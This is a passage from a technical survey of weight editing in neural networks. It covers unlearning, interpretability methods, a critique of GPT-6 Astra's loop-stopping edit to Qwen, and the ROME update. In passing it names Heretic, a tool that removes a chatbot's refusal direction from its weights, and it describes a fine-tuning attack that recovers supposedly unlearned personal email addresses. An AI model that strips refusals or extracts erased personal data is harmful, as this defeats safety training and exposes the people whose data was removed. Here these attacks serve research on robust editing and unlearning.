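Here wᵢⱼ connects activation j to class i, cⱼ is the size of the chosen direction in activation j, and α is the strength of the edit. With α = 2, an activation where cⱼ is 0.3 keeps 40 percent of its influence, and one where cⱼ is 0.6 loses all of it. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the feature.

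Suppressing the church direction cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other nine classes. Flovik got similar results by adapting the rank-one formula of Meng and colleagues, and by steering, which shifts the activations along a direction without changing the weights.

The shrinking factor doesn't depend on the class i, so the edit reduces activation j for every class that uses it. This causes no trouble if few classes do, but Flovik also found a "tower" feature that responded to both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps and slightly improved accuracy on chain saws. It hardly affected churches, which have other distinguishing features such as stained glass. On a dataset with 100 classes, more classes shared features and the side effects were larger. Disabling one of ten labels in a classifier's last layer is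 also much easier than removing a topic from a language model.

### Parameter decomposition

A sparse autoencoder describes activations, so the editor still has to work back to the weights. Parameter decomposition starts with the weights and writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, UVᵀ, with input direction V and output direction U. Any matrix has infinitely many such sums, so the method looks for one in which a given input needs only a few pieces, and an auxiliary network learns which ones. To check that the other pieces are not needed for that input, training searches for the most harmful way of switching them off and requires the output to stay the same.

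This takes a lot of computing power. The largest language model that researchers had fully decomposed by July 2026 had four layers and 28 million weights, not counting those for its vocabulary. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, therefore decompose only the part of a network that handles chosen inputs, and keep the remainder of each matrix in one block, Δ:

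```
W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + … + m_C U_C V_Cᵀ + m_Δ Δ
where Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ)
```

Each number m lies between 0 and 1 and scales its term in the sum. When they are all 1, the sum is the original matrix. On the chosen inputs, the procedure scales Δ down in whatever way does the most harm, so the pieces have to reproduce the model's output without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays at full strength. A penalty on the number of active pieces applies to both kinds of text, which pushes any mechanism that the chosen inputs don't need into Δ. Without the ordinary text, the decomposition would fit the pieces only along the few directions that occur in the chosen inputs and leave them arbitrary in all others.

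Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this on a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, again excluding the vocabulary. As inputs they used two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always finish with "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 248 pieces, about five per matrix. Some mattered for only one of the Python lines and others for both. Several of the shared pieces were also active on general text, for example at the start of every line.

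Ablating the pieces specific to one line erased that line's completion and barely changed the model's predictions on other text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are equal, was below 0.01 on that text. When Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated the decomposition without ordinary text, the new pieces reproduced the two completions just as well, but ablating any of them had heavy side effects.

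They also rewired the model. In the ninth block, they picked two pairs of pieces, one pair in the attention part and one in the MLP, and swapped the output directions U within each pair. They left the input directions unchanged and rescaled the outputs to match. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of real code. Predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. The swap is better evidence of a real mechanism than the erasure, because these were the only two pairs they tried and nothing in the decomposition's training had rewarded making pieces exchangeable.

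The paper calls this "a relatively easy target": two short, memorized sequences, each ending in one particular token. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that removing knowledge about the world will take more work, both in choosing the inputs and in designing the edit. Their attempt at a broader target supports this. They decomposed a four-layer model on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, and found 1,638 pieces. A model made of these pieces alone still predicted CSS fairly well and failed at everything else. But many of the pieces also served other text, so deleting all 1,638 was not a suitable way to remove CSS. They did find single pieces with a narrow role, such as one active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Ablating such a piece made the model worse at CSS without harming other languages, but fell well short of removing the whole skill.

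### Where a fact is and where to edit it

An intuitive way to edit a fact is to find the weights that hold it and change them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this approach with causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues had used to choose a layer. The researcher first adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the right answer. In a sentence about the city of the Space Needle, for example, the probability of "Seattle" drops from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from a run without noise back into a few layers at a time to see which layers restore the answer.

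Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and edited each fact at several layers. A strong trace at a layer did not predict a successful edit there. At the layer that Meng and colleagues' method uses by default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

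Those percentages are a little misleading. The edits achieved more than 96 percent of full success at every layer except the last, so the effect of "choice of layer" is mostly the difference between the last layer and the others. That left little variation for tracing to predict. Still, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and measures of success.

An edit that works at some location is weak evidence that the behaviour resides there. One method made a model more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. The same adjustment did much worse on 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the chosen heads were special. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) later replaced the adjustment with the best one that gradient training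 could find for a given set of heads. Random heads then often did as well as the chosen ones. When 24 randomly picked heads were edited one at a time, five of them worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided having to find where a model stores facts by choosing the location in advance. They taught two language models facts about fictitious authors while allowing changes to only a random tenth of the MLP neurons' output vectors. They ran four unlearning methods on that tenth and, separately, on a different random tenth. The trade-off between forgetting the target facts and keeping other knowledge was about the same in both places, with no significant difference for any method.

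*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests that localization is still useful, though more for making an edit last than for making it work at first. Some ways of locating a fact mainly find the components that turn a recalled fact into an answer. Editing those components leaves the fact in the model, where a question in another format can still retrieve it. Edits made where the fact first enters the residual stream held up better.

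### Backup components

An ablation can fail because the network makes up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single layers of a seven-billion-weight model while it completed factual statements. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the most likely token also lowered it less after the ablation.

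Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later MLP block subtracts 4. After the attention layer is ablated, another attention layer adds 4 that it didn't add before, and the MLP block subtracts only 1, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. McGrath and colleagues found that in the middle layers, these two effects together made up for roughly 70 percent of the loss. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so the recovery comes from later layers responding to different inputs, not from learning.

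*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that part of this apparent repair is not a reaction to damage. Some heads counteract the signal along a particular direction even in the intact model, and they counteract it less when an ablation removes that signal. But some heads do seem to be true backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads one by one from Pythia-410M. The counteracting effect fell almost to zero, while the contribution of backup heads grew.

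Backups are hard to spot in advance. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and earlier research had identified three that copy a person's name to where a sentence needs it, plus eight that act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by how much harm removing each one did. In the intact model, a backup had only a 60 percent chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head, compared with 50 percent for a random ranking. When the heads were ranked instead by how much more each one mattered after the three main heads were removed, the chance rose to 94 percent.

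Removing only the parts that look important may therefore leave the behaviour largely in place, and removing the backup mechanisms too risks harming whatever else they do. Parameter decomposition can also miss backups, because it is designed to use the fewest pieces that reproduce the output and can leave a redundant mechanism in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two independent ways, and their method missed many of the pieces involved. A rough check suggested that the numpy and pandas decomposition was complete but the one for CSS had missed something.

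### Forgotten material that returns

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that researchers testing unlearning should examine a model's weights as well as its behaviour. They located vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts, and found that existing unlearning methods barely change these vectors and mostly suppress them while the model runs. Ablating the vectors directly did remove the knowledge.

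Boglioni and colleagues could check this directly because they had confined the details about each group of invented people to a separate random 5 percent of the weights. (With 1 or 2 percent, the models failed to memorize the details reliably.) They measured precision as the chance that a weight that held the unwanted details shows more sign of the unlearning than one that didn't. AlphaEdit and MemFlex scored 0.50, the same as guessing, and SimNPO scored about 0.52. OracleGrad, which could change only the weights that held the unwanted details, scored 0.91.

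They then briefly fine-tuned the "unlearned" models on other people's personal details and prompted them up to 200 times for each of the 100 email addresses that unlearning should have removed. The models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex again produced a large share of the addresses. Those treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. The fine-tuning examples did not contain the addresses, and the fine-tuning changed only the last two layers, which had never held them, so the addresses must have survived in the earlier layers.

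Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found no advantage in changing the right weights, but they measured how much a model forgot and kept immediately after the edit, not what returned after more training. Both results make sense if an editor can suppress material by changing weights almost anywhere in the network but can erase it only by changing the weights that store it. The evidence about erasure is weaker. Boglioni and colleagues compared OracleGrad with different methods, not with the same method on randomly chosen weights, so some of its advantage may come from the method. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack equally well. Nobody knows which weights to change in an ordinary model, whose training didn't confine anything to a chosen place.

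### Networks with separable parts

Another approach is to train a network whose parts are easier to separate. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so training is less likely to spread a feature over many neurons.

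They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task while every other part was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needs nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the result to the end of the string.

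Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the task. This shows that the circuit is necessary for the task, but a clean removal must also preserve the model's other abilities. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them, so these components may well have other functions too. In harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread across several parts that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

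Knowing the circuit let researchers predict mistakes. One model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. As a partial workaround, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for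 the type of quotation mark and mapped that change onto the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the wrong mark. This changed the dense model's activations while it ran but left its weights as they were.

Even in sparse models, most individual weights have no simple description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, zeroed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for where in a text zeroing that weight would matter. They accepted a rule only if it held up on new text. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled had an accepted rule. In a pair of models with the same design and training text, the share was 9.6 percent in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, a small dense model with ordinary training,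 the share was 0.4 percent.

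## Did editing 0.016 percent of a language model's weights teach it mathematics?

The best-known weight edit of 2026 removed a behaviour that had been hiding a small language model's mathematical ability, although headlines presented it as making the model six times better at mathematics. On 2 November 2026, four MIT researchers (Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab) published a blog post about eight experiments with GPT-6 Astra. In the last experiment, Astra changed 131,072 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school problems, rose from 13.8 to 67.1 percent.

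The edit didn't teach the model mathematics. The original model usually repeated itself until it ran out of space. The edited model did this much less often, so it could finish problems it was already able to solve.

Takehi and colleagues use "weight-space programming" to mean that a language model works out what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and changes the weights to match, without writing a training loop. In other experiments, Astra identified which game a small network played by examining its weights, wrote game-playing networks from scratch, and repaired the controller of a simulated car. The researchers predict that language models will soon do the work of optimizers such as Adam, the formulas that adjust weights during training.

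### Fifty runs and twenty hours

Astra had access to Qwen's weights through a Python session but could not use gradients. It could also run the model on practice problems up to 50 times. The post calls each run a forward pass, but a single run could include hundreds of examples. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem without saying how to fix it. Astra therefore had a strong hint about what to look for.

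According to Franzen, the attempt took 158 turns of conversation, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used the logs to work out how the time was spent. Astra needed 15 minutes to find a direction that marks repetition. It then spent about eight hours and 28 forward passes choosing which weights to change and by how much. It settled on the final edit after about ten hours and used the last 17 passes to retest it.

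Takehi and colleagues also tried budgets of 10 and 25 passes, with much weaker results:

| Percent | Original | 10 passes | 25 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 score | 7.9 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 48.1 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 33.1 |
| IFEval score | 21.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 62.3 |

Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that each budget was run only once, so a second run with 50 passes might have failed, or one with 10 might have succeeded. The result of the final edit is much more certain. The MIT group released the edited model and complete logs, and Barry, a Hugging Face engineer, used them to rebuild the model and repeat the evaluation, measuring 50.9 percent on MATH-500.

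### A direction for repetition

Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. Astra ran all eight through Qwen, recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token, and averaged the vectors separately for the looping and the productive texts. The loop direction u is the looping average minus the productive average, scaled to length 1. If the averages were (2, 5) for looping and (−1, 1) for productive text, the difference would be (3, 4) and u would be (0.6, 0.8).

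The next step was to find weights that write along u. Each neuron in an MLP block multiplies its column of W₂ by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Qwen has 3,584 such columns in each layer. If wⱼ is the column of neuron j, Astra's edit replaces it with

```
wⱼ′ = wⱼ − α (u·wⱼ) u
```

With α = 1, this is the directional ablation from the previous section, applied only to chosen columns. For example, the column (3, 1) has a component of 2.6 along u = (0.6, 0.8), and setting α = 1 would remove all of it. Setting α = 6 would change the column to (−6.36, −11.48), whose component along u is −13, so the neuron's contribution along u would be five times as large and in the opposite direction.

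Astra edited layers 15 and 19 and tried several versions on practice problems. Barry lists these results:

| Columns edited | α | Accuracy on practice problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | about 9 |
| All | 1 | 33 |
| All | 2 | 43 |
| All | 3 | 48 |
| 64 in each layer | 6 | 55 |
| Control with a random direction | | 12.5 |

Each version ran on a fresh batch of problems, so the smaller differences could be noise, but the gap between the loop direction and a random one is too large for that. The final edit used the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most along u in looping text. Each column has 1,024 numbers, and 2 × 64 × 1,024 is 131,072, the number in the headlines. The changes to these numbers all follow from the direction, the list of columns and the value of α, so Astra didn't choose them one by one.

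*A Bias in Disguise* compared the released weights with the original and found the same factor of −5 as in the example above, so the 64 neurons in each layer now push the model away from looping whenever they are active. The other 3,520 columns in each of those layers still write along u. The edit therefore did not delete the loop direction, although some accounts describe it that way.

### Why the edit is a form of steering

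Steering leaves the weights alone, yet Astra's edit has the same effect, as a short calculation shows. Let a be the list of neuron activations in one of the two layers. Let s be a list with one number per neuron, equal to α(u·wⱼ) for the edited columns and zero for the rest. Then the edited matrix and its output are

```
W′  = W − u sᵀ
W′a = Wa − u (sᵀa) = Wa − (s·a) u
```

The product s·a is a single number, so the edited layer produces its old output minus (s·a)u, a multiple of the fixed direction u. Keeping the original weights and subtracting (s·a)u from the output of layers 15 and 19 at every token would produce the same text, apart from rounding errors.

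The simplest kind of steering adds the same vector every time. In Astra's edit, the strength varies with the activations, so Wang and colleagues call it context-dependent activation steering. Suppose two edited neurons have s = (0.6, 0.3). The strength is 1.5 if their activations are (2, 1) in a loop, and 0.3 if they are (0.5, 0) in ordinary reasoning.

The real edit is less selective than that. According to *A Bias in Disguise*, before the edit the neurons wrote only about 40 to 56 percent more along u in looping text than in answers that finished. The edit therefore pushes harder in a loop, but it also pushes a good deal in answers that would finish anyway.

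Wang and colleagues conclude that Astra was applying existing steering techniques rather than editing weights "natively", and they describe this as the behaviour of a clever researcher. The same algebra holds for every rank-one change to an MLP output matrix, including the fact edits of Meng and colleagues, so it doesn't by itself make the edit trivial. The algebra does show that such an edit can do little alone, because the output it adds is always a multiple of one fixed vector, and that multiple is a weighted sum of activations the layer already computes.

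Wang and colleagues made the edit work better by keeping Astra's direction but training s. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the model's own long answers. But Barry got a fairly good direction from the model's own answers after using a simple repetition detector to label which tokens were in a loop.

### Where the extra correct answers came from

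Only 7 percent of the original model's answers on MATH-500 finished within the limit of 32,768 tokens. This nearly capped its score at 7 percent, because an unfinished answer could count only if it already contained a correct final result. In the rerun in *A Bias in Disguise*, the edited model finished 67.8 percent of its answers and 76.8 percent of those were right, so 52.1 percent of all its answers were finished and right.

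With budgets of 10 and 25 passes, the loops in MATH-500 mostly remained and the score hardly changed, which fits the same explanation. In the body of their post, Takehi and colleagues accept that fixing loops is different from improving mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) quotes them as writing that fixing loops "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

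As a control, they used Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. With the same kind of access, Astra raised Gemma's MATH-500 score from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent, a gain it described as "not established". Barry reports that they concluded editing could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but couldn't add an ability the model lacked. The control is suggestive but not decisive, because looping is not the only difference between the two models. Gemma also has about a third as many weights as Qwen and was weak at mathematics to begin with.

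Even the edited Qwen writes long answers, with a median length of 23,000 tokens in the rerun. Most of the gain appears only when the model has room for a very long answer. It scored 6.7 percent with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 27.5 percent with a limit of 16,384.

### Turning thinking off

Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. The loops occur there. Qwen's developers switch the mode off by default, and their documentation warns that this model is especially prone to thinking loops. So the obvious comparison is with the original model in its default setting. Jonathan Coletti ran all four combinations on MATH-500, and Novaknown reports the scores:

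| MATH-500 score (%) | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.4 | 45.8 |
| Edited model | 50.2 | 43.6 |

Switching thinking off raised the original model's score by 38 points without changing any weights. A GitHub user who ran the same test measured a score of 44.0 to 51.7 percent, depending on how one counts the answers. About 1,860 of that user's 2,000 answers hit the token limit with thinking on, compared with 6 with thinking off. The score depends on the token limit here too, and dropped to 30.0 percent with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

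The edited model with thinking on still scored 4.4 points higher than the original with thinking off. A working thinking mode may well help a little, but 4.4 points is far less than 40. In the default setting, with thinking off, the edit made the model slightly worse. Coletti found that it lowered the MATH-500 score by 2.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3), GSM8K by 1.4 and IFEval by 1.7.

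Takehi and colleagues reply in their FAQ that they chose "a reasonable setting where the model loops" and that switching thinking off doesn't fix the weights. This is a fair defence of the claim that Astra repaired a fault, but testing whether the model learned mathematics requires the other baseline, where the model doesn't loop. The post's opening gives only the sixfold rise.

Sampling temperature also matters. A language model picks each token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is the temperature. A higher T makes unlikely tokens more likely, which can break a loop. The MIT group used a temperature of 0.6, while Qwen's documentation recommends 1.0 for thinking mode. The documentation also recommends a limit of 81,920 tokens for competition mathematics.

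An edit can have the same effect as changing the temperature. If it multiplies the vector that enters the last matrix by c, every score z becomes cz, and exp(cz/T) is what the original model would have used at temperature T/c. At T = 0.6, a factor of 0.6 is equivalent to setting the temperature to 1.0. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested this kind of rescaling by itself. It raised MATH-500 from 6.7 to between 20.9 and 22.1 percent, about a third of the gain from the study's full edits, and produced nearly all of their gain on IFEval. This suggests that the jump in instruction following, which looked like an ability spreading to a new area, may have come mostly from the model getting stuck in the same loops less often on that test too.

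### How much of the work needed Astra

The post's summary presents reading raw weights and repairing Qwen side by side, so a reader could easily mistake them for one skill. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) lists what Astra was allowed to use in each experiment. Astra worked from printed weights alone, without code or any way to run the network, only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. It used Python in every experiment on a language model, and in the Qwen experiment it could also run the model. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) also argues for treating the two topics separately.

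The Qwen repair follows a method that human researchers already use. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, compares it to Heretic, a tool that finds the direction behind a chatbot's refusals and removes it from the weights. He argues that a competent researcher faced with a looping model would have written looping and non-looping texts, taken the difference and trimmed the weights responsible. Goedecke wrongly describes the loops as starting after 32,000 tokens, which is where the test cuts answers off. The loops start earlier, but this error doesn't affect his comparison with known methods.

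Barry shows that ordinary optimization can replace the longest part of Astra's search. Once u is fixed, the editor has to choose s so that the push is strong in loops and weak elsewhere. Barry recorded activations for tokens deep inside loops and for tokens well before any loop, and set the problem up like this:

```
make |s₁| + |s₂| + … as small as possible, with
  s·a  ≥ δ      for tokens inside a loop
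 |s·a| ≤ ε      for tokens of productive reasoning
```

All the conditions are linear in s, so this is a linear program, a standard type of problem with reliable solvers. No s meets every condition, so the objective includes a penalty for each violation. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of the entries of s tends to make most of them exactly zero, so the solver also picks the columns. Barry kept eight columns in each layer and solved the problem again. Each solution took about a minute.

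| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, Barry's direction | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

(The count for Astra's edit is slightly below 131,072 because some weights rounded back to their old values.) The linear program does about as well while changing an eighth as many weights. But both of Barry's edits rely on Astra's diagnosis and choice of layers 15 and 19. The solver replaced only Astra's trial and error over columns and strengths.

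The location of the edits is not essential either. Kundu gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, which raised MATH-500 to 51.4, 55.2 and 58.1 percent with 10, 25 and 50 passes. Its edits rescaled the final vector and adjusted the scores of two tokens: "Wait", which the model often writes when it starts rechecking its work, and the marker that ends its thinking. None of the edits changed an internal loop direction. Changing how often a model writes "Wait" seems unlikely to teach it mathematics. On Gemma, Opus did no better than Astra.

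The figure of 0.016 percent also makes the edit sound more delicate than it is. *A Bias in Disguise* used gradient training to adjust 139,750 weights at random positions, slightly more than Astra changed, and accuracy rose from 15.4 to 43.4 percent under a 4,096-token limit. With 1,398 random positions, accuracy reached only 16.3 percent. Apparently, changing as many weights as Astra did can stop the loops almost regardless of where those weights are, as long as some method finds the right values.

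Larger models show a milder form of the fault. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model access to its own weights and practice results. They blocked edits to the output layer and simple rescaling, so that the model couldn't just change its temperature. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, and fewer answers ran out of tokens. In one example, the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions of this kind, and smaller models in the family did worse. The nine-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

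### Six tasks with no single fault

Loops are relatively easy to fix by editing, because a single direction can stop them and almost any finished answer is better than an unfinished one. Hennara and colleagues looked for tasks where no single direction has such an effect. Qwen3.5-0.8B also accepts images, so they chose six tasks that combine vision and language: reading handwriting in Arabic and English, transcribing document pages in both languages, extracting Arabic tables, and solving mathematics problems with pictures. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the model for each task twice, once with a smaller limit on forward passes and once with a larger one. The final tests ran on a separate machine with private data.

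For the reading tasks, the table gives the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. This rate can exceed 1 if the model keeps writing long after it should have stopped. Arabic pages had two test sets.

| Task | Original | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic handwriting | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| English handwriting | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
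| English pages | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Arabic pages, set A | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| Arabic pages, set B | 1.30 | 1.37 | 1.18 |
| Arabic tables | 1.39 | no edit | 1.46 |
| Visual mathematics (accuracy, %) | 24.8 | 19.9 | 17.1 |

The biggest success was on English pages and came from correcting the format. The model gave 75 to 90 percent of its first-token probability to web-page code or a code-block marker, and then wrote the rest of the page that way. Once it started in the right format, it read well. Opus adjusted the first-token probabilities with rank-one changes in the last layer, and the error rate fell by almost half.

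Getting even this right took many attempts, because lowering one token's probability raises the others. Suppose the model gives web-page code a probability of 0.80, a code block 0.15 and the right opening 0.05. If an edit removes the web-page code, the code block rises to 0.75 and the right opening only to 0.25. Something like this happened in five of the six tasks. On the Arabic tables, suppressing about 70 formatting tokens mostly made the model write spaces. Opus did better when it matched the whole distribution of first tokens to that of correct answers.

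If the problem is a formatting convention, changing the weights may not be the best way to fix it. A simple text rule that put spaces before punctuation raised the practice score on English handwriting by 0.021, and the weight edit achieved about 60 percent of that. On Arabic pages, converting the format automatically gained 0.085, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the edits. The analysis was useful in both cases, since somebody had to identify the formatting problem before writing a rule for it.

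In visual mathematics, both runs shortened the model's answers because a 256-token limit cut off more than two thirds of them on the practice problems. Finished answers were right 67 to 75 percent of the time, while cut-off answers were right only 4 to 7 percent of the time. One early version taught the model to skip its reasoning, which lowered the practice score from 26.6 to 14.1 percent. Opus repaired that version, but the private problems were harder and needed the missing steps. With the larger-budget edit, the model got about 19 fewer of the 246 private questions right than the original model did.

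The change of test doesn't explain this loss. With the smaller-budget edit for Arabic handwriting, which Opus made without seeing any mathematics, the model scored 27.6 percent on the same private questions, within noise of the original. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models edit other networks, also concludes that language models can't yet patch large language models precisely enough to avoid serious collateral damage.

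Arabic handwriting is the clearest test of whether an edit can add an ability, because the model fails at the reading itself. The score improved from 0.82 to 0.66, which Hennara and colleagues attribute to the model writing more consistently what it already half recognized, rather than learning to read. Its mistakes often began with one unlikely token and continued from there, and the edit corrected some of these tokens in the last layer, after the reading had taken place. A few runaway answers can also shift this average. The larger budget made the result worse than no edit.

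Opus did try to change how the model processes images by editing the connector, which passes image information to the language layers, but results got worse at every level of difficulty. No edit to the connector or the vision part survived in any of the twelve runs. These results come from one editor working on one small model, with two runs per task, so they don't prove that no suitable edit exists. Suitable weights probably exist for a model of this kind, because Hennara and colleagues had earlier used gradient training on similar data to teach small models to read Arabic.

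## Can a single fact be replaced?

Researchers can make a language model place the Space Needle in Paris by adding one small matrix to its weights, and the model then gives the new answer to most rewordings of the question. But the edit usually leaves much of what follows from the new fact unchanged. Replacing a fact is easier than adding an ability such as recognizing Arabic handwriting, because the editor only has to supply a different answer. Facts are also the most studied target for precise edits, so the limits are well documented.

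A fact here consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". An edit replaces the object.

### An MLP layer as a memory

The best-known methods treat W₂, the second matrix of an MLP block, as a memory. The neuron activations it takes as input serve as a key, and its output, which the block adds to the residual stream, is the value stored under that key. When the model processes "Space Needle", the activations at the last token act as the key for that building, and the matrix returns a vector containing what the layer stores about it. Attention layers later copy this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

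One matrix can hold several such pairs. A matrix whose columns are a and b returns a for the key (1, 0) and b for the key (0, 1), and the pairs don't interfere because the keys are perpendicular. But a matrix with n columns can have at most n perpendicular keys. In Qwen3.5-0.8B the limit is 3,584 per layer, and ordinary text produces far more keys than that, so many of them overlap.

### Deriving the ROME update

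Meng and colleagues named their method ROME, for rank-one model editing. They assume that training has made the matrix W (short for W₂) the best possible memory for some set of old keys and values. Let the columns of K be the old keys and the columns of V the matching values. "Best" means that W minimizes the total squared difference between WK and V, and setting the derivative to zero gives

```
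W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ
```

The editor wants a new matrix W′ that returns exactly the new value v for the key k and otherwise keeps the total error as small as possible. Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimizing something under a condition, introduce an unknown vector Λ and change the equation to

```
W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ
```

Write C for KKᵀ and subtract the first equation from the second. V drops out, so the editor doesn't need a list of what the layer stores. Multiplying by the inverse of C, which is symmetric, then gives the update:

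```
(W′ − W) C = Λ kᵀ
W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ
```

The condition W′k = v determines Λ:

```
Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)
```

The numerator is the difference between the new value and the one the layer currently returns, and the denominator is a single number. C again comes from Wikipedia text.

The same formula shows what happens to any other key q:

```
W′q = Wq + s (v − Wk)    where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk
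```

Every key receives some share s of the change intended for k. Take the simplest case, where W and C are both the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The layer now returns (1, 0) for k, so the gap is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, and the new matrix is

```
W′ = | 1  0 | + | −1  0 | = | 0  0 |
     | 0  1 |   |  1  0 |   | 1  1 |
```

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended, and the perpendicular key (0, 1) returns what it did before. But an unrelated key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return (0.6, 0.8), now returns (0, 1.4), a shift of (−0.6, 0.6), or 0.6 of the full change. If that key belongs to another building, the edit has partly applied the move to Paris to that building too. Whether the model's answer about that building changes depends on how far the old answer scored above the alternatives.

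In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured such leaks in three real models. For 1,000 pairs of facts per model, they recorded how similar the model's internal vectors for the two facts were, edited one fact, and measured how far the model's predictions about the other moved. The rank correlation between similarity and movement was between 0.70 and 0.92 for all five editing methods. This pattern matches the formula's prediction, although they compared residual-stream vectors rather than keys and chose pairs that covered a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise a correlation. The two facts need not be related in meaning, so an editor can't identify the facts at risk from the topic alone.

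### ROME on single facts

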